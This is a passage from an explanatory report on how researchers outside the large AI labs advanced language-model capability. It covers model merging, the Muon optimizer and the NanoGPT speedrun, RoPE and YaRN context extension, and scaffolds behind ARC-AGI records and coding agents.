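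The evidence for "about as well" is thin, because TNG's main measure averaged the 30 problems of the AIME exam with MT-Bench, a chat test graded by a language model. Others do use these models, though. By late May one hosting service was processing almost 5 billion tokens a day with R1T Chimera. *IsabeLLM* (2026), a project that uses language models to write formal proofs, replaced R1 with R1T Chimera's successor, R1T2 Chimera, which also includes DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. Successful proofs took 1.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for R1. The project chose the merge for its speed and stability, though it called the merge "arguably less advanced" than R1.

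### Merges against their best parent and against joint training

Sakana AI and TNG each picked parents with clearly different strengths, while Hitit and colleagues tested merging on models that people had uploaded publicly. They took four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, merged 12 public fine-tuned versions of each in many combinations, and ran the results on 16 general benchmarks. Of the six merging methods, only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, gave reliable gains. Merging all 12 versions beat the base model by about one point on average.

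For three of the four base models, this merge also beat the best single parent, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. But the parents were mostly easy to beat, since only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions scored higher than the base they started from. For two of those three base models, even the best version scored lower than the base. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, one version improved on the base by about two points and beat the merge. The merge therefore beat its best parent only where no parent had improved much on the base.

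Joint training, meaning one fine-tuning run on all the parents' data together, is a harder comparison, and the results are split.

- He and colleagues trained specialists in five areas, including mathematics, coding and safety. Merges of models with 8 or 9 billion weights kept over 90% of the specialists' performance, and the best merges of smaller models about 80%. Joint training usually did better in those five areas, but the merges forgot less of what the base model knew.
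- Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task Code LLMs*, combined writing code with summarising it. Joint training won for models with about 1.5 billion weights, and merging won narrowly at 7 billion. One merge scored 92.7% on a coding test where the specialist scored 90.9%, a difference of three problems out of 164.
- *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no significant difference on 168 tasks with an 8-billion-weight model. The training was short and the gaps between models were smaller than the noise, so this is weak evidence that the methods are equal.
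- *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) found joint training far ahead for a model that makes decisions in a single pass. It kept more than 100% of the specialists' gains in both of its runs, and in the second run that was 65 points more than plain averaging kept.

Zhu and colleagues offer a plausible reason why model size matters. In their small models, the two tasks changed many of the same weights and interfered with each other, while in the larger ones they changed mostly different weights.

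He and colleagues estimate that training all the specialists takes about as much compute as joint training, so merging doesn't save compute if one group has to do all of it. It saves a lot when other people have already trained the specialists and published only the weights. Merging also helps when data are scarce. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) found that with only a few examples per task, merging made better use of them than fine-tuning did. Hobbyists are often in both situations.

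### Whether a merge has passed the frontier

None of these merges advanced frontier capability. Sakana AI's best model trailed GPT-4 by more than 20 points on the task Sakana chose. R1T Chimera roughly matched R1, but OpenAI's o1 had already reached R1's level on AIME.

Merging is unlikely to produce a frontier result because it adjusts so few values. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) notes that tuning the coefficients only searches the space that the parents' task vectors span. Merging three models with 7 billion weights each leaves only three coefficients to adjust, while fine-tuning can change all 7 billion weights separately. Combining skills can still produce answers that no parent gave, as it did in Japanese. But to pass the frontier this way, a community would probably need parents close to it, and closed labs keep their weights private.

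Some labs merge their own models. According to He and colleagues, Meta averaged versions of Llama 3 that it had trained with different settings, to make the result more robust, and the Canadian company Cohere merged separately trained specialists to build its Command A model. Klagges and colleagues report that Moonshot tried merging a model that reasons at length with one that reasons briefly, but found that fine-tuning with a penalty for long answers gave more efficient models.

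Meta's use of merging comes closest to a method advance, since the largest Llama 3.1 model was level with the best closed model for a time in 2024. Meta used plain averaging, which Hitit and colleagues trace to a 2022 research paper, not to the more elaborate recipes that filled the leaderboard. A paper by He and colleagues gives no figure for how much averaging improved Llama 3, and it describes merging as still rare in the development of large models.

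## Training and context-length methods that began outside the large labs

Besides merging weights that others have trained, outsiders can improve training itself. The best-documented example is Muon, an algorithm that grew out of a public contest to train a tiny language model quickly. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have since used it on large models, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

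### What an optimizer does

Each training step computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the weights. The simplest optimizer moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each gradient is noisy because it comes from one batch of text, so most optimizers follow the momentum, a running average of recent gradients.

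The standard optimizer for over a decade has been Adam, which also tracks how large each weight's gradient usually is:

W ← W − η · M / (√V + ε)

W is a table of weights, η is the learning rate, which scales the step, M is the momentum, V is a running average of the squared gradients, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam thus gives each weight its own step size. AdamW, the version most language models use, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

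Adam treats a table of weights as one long list and ignores its rows and columns. But the table is a matrix, which turns one list of numbers into another, and any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength known as a singular value. Muon keeps the patterns in the momentum and makes their strengths nearly equal:

M ← μM + G
W ← W − η · polar(M)

G is the new gradient, and μ sets how much older gradients count. If M = UΣVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ hold the patterns and Σ holds their strengths, then polar(M) = UVᵀ.

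Suppose that on the first training step a two-by-two table has a gradient with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). This is 9 times pattern A, in which all four entries are 0.5, plus 1 times pattern B, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). On this step Adam divides each entry by its own size, so all four become 1, which is twice pattern A and none of pattern B. Muon changes the multipliers 9 and 1 to 1 and 1, which gives A plus B, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

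| | Top row | Bottom row | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Adam's first step | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Muon's step, exact | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon's step, as computed | 0.73, −0.02 | −0.02, 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The last row differs from the exact answer because finding U and V exactly is too slow on graphics chips. Muon approximates them with Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here √82 or about 9.06, and calls the result X. Then it repeats one formula five times:

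X ← 3.4445·X − 4.7750·XXᵀX + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X

XXᵀX contains the same patterns as X with their strengths cubed, and (XXᵀ)²X contains them with their strengths raised to the fifth power. Each round therefore replaces every strength x with 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ and leaves the patterns unchanged. In the example, the strengths start at 0.99 and 0.11. The weaker one goes to 0.37, 1.05, 0.68, 1.13 and finally 0.75, while the stronger one ends at 0.70, so a ninefold difference shrinks to about 7%. The strengths fluctuate around 1 because Muon's inventor chose coefficients that raise small values quickly, and he found that the fluctuation did little harm.

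It is less certain why equal strengths should help. A few strong patterns usually dominate a language model's gradient, and the weak ones may carry rarer information that the model also needs to learn. But a weak pattern may also be noise, which Muon amplifies. Srivastava (2025) notes in *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* that Muon has no mechanism for identifying noisy directions, while Adam takes smaller steps where gradients vary a lot. Newer variants such as NorMuon add a similar correction.

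### The NanoGPT speedrun

In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published code that trained a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. The researcher Keller Jordan turned this into a race, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, which means giving the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 3.8%. They can change almost anything except the data, but they must submit enough runs to show that the result isn't due to luck.

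Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists the early records. The later ones in this table come from other accounts of the contest.

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's code |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate, rotary position embeddings |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several changes to the model's design |
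| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | A faster way to compute attention over a longer context |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Many small changes by six people |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | |
| Later in 2026 | 1.23 minutes | |

Jordan led the small, loose group that developed Muon, and he worked out much of the method in an earlier race to train a small image classifier. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who had sent him a draft paper, suggested using Newton–Schulz iteration. Vlado Boza then found that Muon works better when it treats three matrices in the attention mechanism separately. Yuchen Jin paid for most of the computing time and tested Muon on larger models.

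The contest also answers a common objection to new optimizers, that their inventors compare a carefully tuned new method with a badly tuned Adam. Researchers have published dozens of optimizers that supposedly beat Adam, and almost nobody uses them, often for this reason. In the speedrun, a new method has to beat the previous record, which rivals have already tuned. A Muon step also takes longer than an Adam step, so anyone who could make Adam learn as much per step would set a record by switching back, and nobody has. Srivastava quotes Jordan explaining why he never wrote a formal paper about Muon: "I only trust speedruns."

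Most of the contest's progress came from ideas that already existed. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, used Anthropic's Claude Code to classify the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest made it only another 1.6 times faster. Muon, which made training 1.26 times faster, accounts for about half of that last factor in multiplicative terms. It was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contestants were mostly catching up with published research. About a third of the later records contained a new idea.

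AI agents may share more of this work with human contestants in future. For two weeks in spring 2026, the start-up Prime Intellect ran two AI coding agents on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and some settings. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. The gain is only 2%, but few volunteers could afford that much computing.

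### From 124 million weights to a trillion

Success on a model this small proves little about large ones. Dial (2025) noted in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* that many recent tricks had appeared only in the contest's own code. A commenter on the post compared contestants to hobbyists who grow common bacteria a little better but are unlikely to produce anything useful to well-funded companies. Jordan agreed that some of the tricks would probably not scale. In late 2024 nobody knew whether Muon would work on models with more than 20 billion weights, or whether developers could distribute its calculations across a large cluster.

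Moonshot answered much of this in February 2025 with a paper, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, and a model called Moonlight. *MuonAll* (2025), a paper on a variant of Muon, reports that Moonlight has 16 billion weights, 3 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?*, Moonshot claimed that Muon needed roughly half as much compute as AdamW. Moonshot had to make two changes to achieve this.

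The first change was adding weight decay. Some weights grew too large over a long training run, and Moonshot found that Muon with weight decay beat both the original Muon and AdamW. Weight decay did more harm than good in the speedrun. Those runs last a few minutes and end before the weights have time to grow, so the problem could not have appeared there.

The second change fixes the size of the steps. Equalising the singular values gives a 1,024-by-1,024 table entries of about 1/32 on average, and a 4,096-by-4,096 table entries of about 1/64. The larger the table, the less each weight moves. Moonshot compensated by multiplying the step by a factor that grows with the table:

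W ← W − η · (ρ · √max(n, m) · polar(M) + λW)

Here n and m are the numbers of rows and columns, λ sets the weight decay, and ρ is the typical update size the developer wants, chosen to match AdamW's. With ρ at 0.2, the factor is 6.4 for the smaller table and 12.8 for the larger one, and each entry ends up at about 0.2 in both. A developer can therefore switch from AdamW to Muon and keep the same learning rate.

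Other developers have copied this recipe almost unchanged. *MeqMuon* (2026), another paper on improving Muon, reports that Moonlight and Kimi K2 set ρ to 0.2 and DeepSeek-V4 sets it to 0.18. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. PyTorch, a free software library that many developers use to train models, now includes Muon and offers both Jordan's and Moonshot's step sizes.

The batch size, or the amount of text used in each training step, also increased partway through training for both Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Large batches let a developer spread one step over more chips, but beyond some size the extra text is wasted. Muon makes good use of larger batches than Adam does. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested this on models with 30 billion and 72 billion weights. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the ordinary batch size and kept improving as batches grew, while AdamW did not.

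### Flaws and doubts since

Outside estimates of Muon's advantage vary widely. Muon reached any given loss with 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP in experiments in *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025), which is consistent with Moonshot's result. But according to calwoo's summary in *Muon*, Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that the advantage shrank with model size, from a factor of 1.3 or 1.4 to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. In controlled tests in *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026), Muon did not consistently beat Adam.

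Batch size probably explains part of the disagreement, since the two optimizers perform more similarly at ordinary batch sizes than at very large ones. Three rival companies, each paying for its own chips, also adopted an optimizer that is harder to run than AdamW. This is evidence that it saves something, since they would otherwise have had good reason to drop it, but it doesn't show that the saving is as large as half.

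Muon's steps also turned out to need more compute than its inventors expected. They had estimated that Newton–Schulz iteration would add only 0.5% to the compute on Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a competing method, explains that this estimate is too low because it holds only if chips divide the work perfectly. In the available software, many chips repeat the same calculation, and dividing the work better would mean sending much more data between them.

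*Gram Newton-Schulz* reports that Muon's extra step takes 2% to 17% of total training time, depending on the set-up, and presents a method that cuts the step's time by 40–50%. Most weight tables are much longer than they are wide, and polar(X) equals (XXᵀ)^(−1/2)·X. For a 1,000 by 4,000 table, XXᵀ is only 1,000 by 1,000, so the program can do nearly all of the iteration on the smaller table and return to the full one at the end.

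Muon only partly replaces Adam. Developers still use AdamW for the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, and for weights stored as single lists. When Moonshot fine-tuned an existing public model, Muon only matched AdamW.

### Whose advance Muon is

Muon's main idea is older than the contest. In 2018, Google researchers introduced Shampoo, an optimizer that rescales a whole table of weights using its rows and columns. Bernstein and Newhouse showed that Shampoo without its running averages is equivalent to Muon without momentum. Other researchers had used slower methods to equalise the strengths of a gradient's different directions in 2015 and 2022, though an ordinary, well-tuned optimizer did better in the 2022 tests. Jordan's group added the right order of operations, a fast approximation and a convincing test. Moonshot then supplied the two changes and the compute that made Muon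 useful for large models.

Academics have kept improving Muon. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*, mathematicians at its Flatiron Institute and New York University worked out the best coefficients for each round of the iteration, whereas Jordan had used the same set for all five. Their method, Polar Express, is now part of the record-setting speedrun entries. The article also says that retraining a small chatbot now costs $48 instead of $43,000, but Muon explains little of that drop. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, an analysis of the speedrun, estimates that between 2019 and 2024 the price of a chip operation fell about tenfold, and that better data and better use of it cut the cost by another factor of three.

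Muon meets the definition of a method advance for open-weight labs, whose best models use it. Whether it has moved the frontier depends on closed labs, which rarely disclose their optimizers. Jordan now works at OpenAI, so the company knows about Muon, but that doesn't prove it uses Muon to train its flagship models. Noah Amsel, one of the Polar Express researchers, told the Simons Foundation that "frontier-scale" language models use their method, but he didn't name any. OpenAI or Google may also have already had an equally good private optimizer, in which case Muon gave them no improvement.

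If closed labs did adopt Muon and had nothing comparable, one can roughly estimate how much time it saved them. The speedrun analysis estimates that algorithmic progress on small models cuts the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At this pace, the twofold saving that Moonshot claims equals about 18 months of progress, and a 1.1-fold saving equals ten weeks. Another estimate in the same analysis, based on larger models, is a factor of 2.8 a year, which would reduce these figures to eight months and about five weeks. These are upper limits, because a rich company could have bought more chips instead of waiting for a better algorithm.

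Muon may have sped up frontier progress by anywhere from nothing to more than a year, though a few weeks to a few months seems the more reasonable guess. Its effect on the spread of AI capability is easier to see, since it made large training runs cheaper for companies that publish their model weights.

### Longer contexts from a forum

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. LLaMA had a window of 2,048 tokens when it leaked in 2023, and Llama 2 had 4,096, both too short for a long report. Retraining from scratch on longer texts would have cost far more than hobbyists could afford, but they found they could extend the window by changing how the model represents each token's position.

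Most open models encode position with rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. To decide how much attention one token should pay to another, the model compares two lists of numbers, one for each token. RoPE groups the numbers into pairs and rotates each pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle that depends on the token's position. At position m, pair d turns by m·θ_d, where

θ_d = 10,000^(−2d/D)

and D is the length of the list. The first pair turns by 57 degrees per token and the last ones hardly move. Because both tokens' lists rotate, the result of the comparison depends on the distance between the tokens.

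Beyond the training length, the slow pairs reach angles the model has never seen, and its output becomes incoherent. In 2023 a hobbyist with the username kaiokendev found a simple fix, at about the same time as researchers at Meta, which was to divide every position by the stretching factor s. To extend a 2,048-token window to 8,192, s is 4, so the token at position 6,000 gets the angles of position 1,500, which the model saw in training. A little fine-tuning then helps the model adjust.

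With s at 4, neighbouring tokens differ by 14 degrees in the fastest pair instead of 57, so the model has more trouble telling which of two adjacent words came first. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model's context length could be extended only about eightfold this way before its output got worse, even after fine-tuning.

A user called bloc97 posted a better version, "NTK-aware" scaling, on Reddit. It slows the slow pairs a lot and the fast pairs very little, by replacing the 10,000 in the formula with a larger number. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory that predicts networks will have trouble learning fine detail if their inputs lack fast-changing components. Another user, emozilla, then posted a version in which the stretching factor grows with the length of the text, so short texts are unaffected and the model needs no fine-tuning.

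The remaining difficulty was that nobody could calculate the best replacement for 10,000 in advance. YaRN, the method that followed, treats each pair according to how many full turns r it makes within the original window:

θ′ = (1 − γ) · θ/s + γ · θ, with γ = (r − α) / (β − α), kept between 0 and 1

For Llama models, Peng and colleagues recommend α = 1 and β = 32. Pairs that make more than 32 turns keep their speed because they carry information about nearby tokens. Pairs that make less than one turn slow down by the full factor s, and the rest slow down by an intermediate amount.

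For example, a model with lists of 128 numbers might have its window stretched 16 times, from 4,096 tokens to 65,536. A pair of numbers that needs 628 tokens for one turn makes 6.5 turns in the original window. Its γ is (6.5 − 1) / 31, or 0.18, so its new speed is 0.82/16 + 0.18 = 0.23 times the old one. A full turn then takes 2,739 tokens.

| Tokens per full turn, originally | After dividing all positions by 16 | With YaRN's formula |
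|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 101 | 6.3 |
| 63 | 1,005 | 63 |
| 628 | 10,053 | 2,739 |
| 6,283 | 100,531 | 100,531 |

YaRN also sharpens attention, because a longer text spreads it over more tokens. It multiplies the attention scores by (0.1·ln s + 1)², which is about 1.63 when s is 16. Peng and colleagues found this formula by trial on four sizes of LLaMA.

YaRN needed a tenth of the training tokens that earlier methods did. The group extended Llama 2's context length to 65,536 tokens by fine-tuning it on books for 400 steps, or about 1.7 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of what Meta had used for pretraining. They lacked the compute for a separate run to 131,072 tokens, so they trained the finished model for another 200 steps. The training texts were still 65,536 tokens long, but the model worked on texts twice that length.

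This is a clear case of hobbyists doing research. The paper's first two authors, Peng and Quesnelle, had posted the earlier versions as bloc97 and emozilla. By the time the paper came out, they worked at the start-up Nous Research, and a co-author belonged to EleutherAI. Companies picked up the ideas quickly. Meta's Code Llama, a programming model from August 2023, raised the constant from 10,000 to a million, and Alibaba's Qwen 7B used emozilla's version. YaRN appears in the published configuration files of DeepSeek-V3 and of the two gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. The gpt-oss models use the same 32-fold extension, from 4,096 tokens, that Peng's group had tested on Llama 2.

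So at least one closed lab has used a method from a Reddit thread, though in models that it gave away. But context extension didn't advance the frontier when it appeared, because Anthropic had offered a 100,000-token window since May 2023. It gave people with downloaded models the long context that paying customers already had, perhaps a few months before companies would have supplied it to them. Hobbyists had almost no lead over Meta on basic position scaling.

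### Other methods from outside

There is a stronger case that RoPE, the method the hobbyists modified, helped the frontier. Its first author, Jianlin Su, developed it in 2021 at Zhuiyi, a small Chinese company. EleutherAI used it in its open model GPT-NeoX, and Google used it in PaLM, which had 540 billion weights and was among the strongest models in the world in 2022. So far, no closed lab is documented to have used Muon in a flagship model. It is unclear how much RoPE mattered, since Google could have trained PaLM with another way of encoding position. Su later went to Moonshot, where he wrote an explanation of why the company chose Muon, according to notes by chizkidd (2026).

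Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention in 2022 to remove a bottleneck in attention, which compares every token with every other. For a text of 8,192 tokens, that means 67 million scores in each part of the calculation, and moving them in and out of a chip's main memory takes longer than computing them. FlashAttention works through the scores in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory, never stores the full table, and gets the same answer apart from rounding. Peng and colleagues relied on it to train on long texts, and a later version set a speedrun record. According to the speedrun analysis, the main value of such improvements is that they let developers build models that would otherwise be impractical, so FlashAttention can matter more at the frontier than its direct savings suggest.

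A third case is harder to judge. By several later accounts, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, noticed in 2020 that the model did arithmetic better if a character in the story explained each step. Google researchers published the same idea in January 2022 under the name chain-of-thought prompting, and today's reasoning models are trained to work this way without being asked. If the players led the labs to this idea, it may be an open community's most valuable contribution. But no record shows that Google's researchers learned of it from the players, and the labs would probably have found it at about the same time anyway, because working step by step is an obvious approach to try on a model that fails at arithmetic.

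## Independent systems built around other developers' models

The players of AI Dungeon got better arithmetic out of GPT-3 by changing only what they typed. Outsiders now also improve models' results with software called a scaffold, or harness, which sends a model its questions, gives it tools such as a place to run code, and checks and selects its answers. The model's weights stay the same, so anyone who can pay for an API can build a scaffold on the strongest models that closed labs sell, whereas outsiders who distil, merge or fine-tune models usually start some months behind the frontier.

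### Why repeated attempts raise a score

The arithmetic is the same as when a developer samples a teacher model several times and keeps only the correct answers. If a model is right in 20% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a checker identifies correct answers perfectly, the chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 67% for five attempts and 89% for ten.

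Few problems come with a perfect checker. Suppose instead that the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and that the scaffold submits the first accepted answer, or any answer if none is accepted. Out of 100 attempts, 20 are right and 18 of those pass, but 8 of the 80 wrong ones also pass. An accepted answer is therefore right 69% of the time (18 out of 26).

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Imperfect checker |
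|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |

With the imperfect checker, the score cannot exceed 69%, regardless of the number of attempts. Accepting every right answer would raise this limit only to 71%, but accepting 1% of wrong answers instead of 10% would raise it to 96%. Most of the difficulty in building a scaffold is rejecting wrong answers that look right.

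How much retrying helps also depends on how independent the attempts are. A model that scores 20% on a test may solve the same fifth of the problems every time and never solve the rest, in which case retrying gains nothing. Builders try to make attempts more independent by varying the prompt, the tools or the model.

Some scaffolds have no checker and submit the most common answer. This works if the wrong answers are all different. If 20% of attempts are right and 40% make the same mistake, the mistake wins the vote, and extra attempts make that more certain.

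### Johan Land's record on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Solvers get two guesses. They can use the example pairs to reject wrong rules, but several rules may fit the pairs and give different answers for the new grid.

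On 3 February 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, announced that a system by Johan Land, an independent researcher, had scored 72.9% on its unpublished puzzles. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, had scored 54.2%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the system, which collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle from three companies' models. It sends them the puzzle's grids as text or as a picture, or asks them for a program that carries out the transformation.

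| | Text | Picture | Program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the first eight answers largely agree, the system skips the rest. It then runs three judges, which are separate calls to GPT-5.2. Each judge receives all the answers with their full reasoning and picks the two most likely. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, and the system submits the two grids with the most points.

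Land kept full records of a run on the public version of the benchmark, which has 167 test grids. At least one of the collected answers was right for 144 of them, and the system solved 128. It discarded a right answer on 17 grids, and on one other a judge pieced together a right answer from several wrong ones. The attempts were far from independent. Of the 130 grids that got the full set of 29 answers, 22 had no right answer. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being right, that would happen on about one grid in 650.

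Each full run cost about $2,400, so Land estimated the effects of some parts from the records instead of rerunning the system without them. A vote on the same answers would have solved 120 grids. The judges added seven, and the pieced-together answer added one more. On one puzzle, 12 answers shared one mistake, 8 shared another, and only one was right. The judges saw that the examples left the treatment of the grid's border open, and used the two guesses to cover both readings. Of the 130 grids, seven had a right answer only among the programs, six only among the pictures and two only among the text answers. The records aren't enough to measure how much the system gained from mixing models from different companies, because GPT-5.2 produced most of the answers and did all the judging.

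Land also reports that detailed instructions made the models perform worse. When he told them to identify the objects and then describe the transformation, they followed the template and converged on the same wrong answers, so he kept a short prompt.

The system cost $38.99 per puzzle on the unpublished set. A single call to GPT-5.2 at its highest setting cost $1.90 and scored 52.9%, so Land's system scored 20 points higher at about 20 times the cost. He blames some of the expense on OpenAI's unreliable API. During the public run, which cost $19.69 per puzzle, 84% of his calls to GPT-5.2 failed. He ran the system once on each set. With 120 puzzles, luck could easily move the score by four points, but not by 18.

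By this report's definitions, Land's system was a capability advance, the first so far by somebody outside the companies. But nine days after it was announced, Google's upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think reportedly scored 84.6%. Land had submitted his system on 15 December 2025, 59 days before Google's announcement, though Google presumably also had its model for some time before announcing it. Land's head start was therefore somewhere between nothing and two months.

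Another outsider might have set much the same record without Land. According to The Decoder, the start-up Poetiq claimed 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per puzzle, and the average human test-taker scores 60%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that the benchmark's official human score of 100% means only that at least two people solved at least part of each puzzle. A week after Land's record, Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) claimed 85.28% on the public puzzles with Anthropic's new Opus 4.6.

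### Earlier records that labs overtook

The same thing had happened at least twice before. Berman recalls in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that he took first place on the older and easier ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 with 53.6%. Two weeks later OpenAI's o3-preview beat him, scoring over 75% according to The Decoder.

A year later Poetiq held the record on ARC-AGI-2 with a refinement loop, a scaffold that tests each of the model's answers, sends back the errors and prompts it for a better one. According to ARC Prize (2025), the loop raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which ARC Prize listed as the top commercial model, scored 37.6%. By 3 February GPT-5.2 Pro had matched Poetiq's score at half the price. Land's paper lists Poetiq's 54% as a standalone model's score, which understates how much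 of the leaderboard outsiders had already built.

Poetiq's scaffold did about as well as the next strong model, while o3-preview and the upgraded Deep Think beat Berman's and Land's systems by wide margins. A scaffold seems to achieve early some of what a stronger model will soon do by itself. Poetiq's and Land's scaffolds also cost many times more per question than a single call to the underlying model.

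### The ARC Prize contests

ARC Prize also runs a yearly contest on Kaggle, where entrants get a fixed amount of computing power and cannot call closed models. Because their systems must run on weights they hold themselves, the contest is a fair measure of what open communities can do without the closed labs.

A team called the ARChitects won in 2024 with 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, about 20 points below o3-preview. Their main technique was test-time training, in which the system briefly fine-tunes its model on each puzzle's examples, and on altered copies such as recoloured grids, before it answers. This changes the model's weights, so it isn't strictly a scaffold, but it serves the same purpose of using more computing on each question.

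In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2 and drew 1,455 teams. NVARC won with 24.03%, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, NVARC extended the ARChitects' 2024 method and relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles. The winning entry scored about 14 points below Opus 4.5 and 30 below Poetiq's scaffold, but it cost $0.20 per puzzle against $2.20 for Opus 4.5. NVIDIA identifies NVARC's two members as its own researchers, who fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights.

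The year's most surprising result was probably the Tiny Recursive Model, which won the contest's prize for the best paper. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau invented the model, which has 7 million weights, about 570 times fewer than NVARC's. It holds a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. An even smaller program, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 on one gaming card.

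None of these scores came near the frontier, and a network trained only on grid puzzles can do nothing else. The results do show that a puzzle a large language model fails to solve may need very little computing with a suitable method, and that individuals can find such methods. The idea also spread quickly, since NVARC's system included components from the Tiny Recursive Model within the same contest.

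ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) sets a 2026 target of 85% within Kaggle's limits. ARC Prize (2026) promises the grand prize to the top score even if nobody reaches the target, and has scheduled the results for 4 December.

A second track uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In June the start-up Tufa Labs won the track's first interim prize with a scaffold around Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, a downloadable model with 27 billion weights. The model plays by writing and running short Python programs. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse, and credited its gains to better base models and to showing the model the board as an image. The third-placed entrant built a framework that could propose several moves and choose among them, but got his best score with those features switched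 off.

### Open-source coding agents

Programming suits scaffolds well because a program's tests are a ready-made way to check the model's work. A coding agent lets a model search through files, edit them, run the tests and try again. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University released SWE-agent, one of the earliest coding agents that others could study. It gave GPT-4 Turbo a few compact commands for finding and changing code, and the model fixed 18% of 300 real software faults, compared with 11% when it had only an ordinary command line.

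Anthropic built on SWE-agent's code when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on similar faults that October, so at least one closed lab used an academic scaffold directly. Anthropic also simplified the design, giving Claude little more than a command line and an editor. Other borrowing is hard to prove because labs seldom say where a product feature came from, and because letting a model run commands and read the errors is an obvious idea that several groups had at about the same time.

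Coding agents have since spread to problems outside software. Symbolica's system for ARC-AGI-2 is a 350-line agent that solves puzzles by writing Python. The company reports that it raised GPT-5.2's score by 10 points and Opus 4.5's by 20, so the weaker model gained more. General-purpose agents do less well on unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize adapted the open-source agent OpenClaw to play the ARC-AGI-3 games, and in May 2026 it scored 5.2% and cost $2,912. A month earlier, an agent that wrote confirmed facts about each game into a file had a reported score of 43.9% for $1,406 on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Its developers could study those games beforehand, and ARC Prize doesn't verify the leaderboard's scores.

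In 2025 ARC Prize predicted that labs would build general improvements of this sort into what they sell ("behind the API"), and that outsiders would keep an edge only on specific tasks where they had special knowledge and a good way to check results. The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 fit the first half of that prediction.

### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

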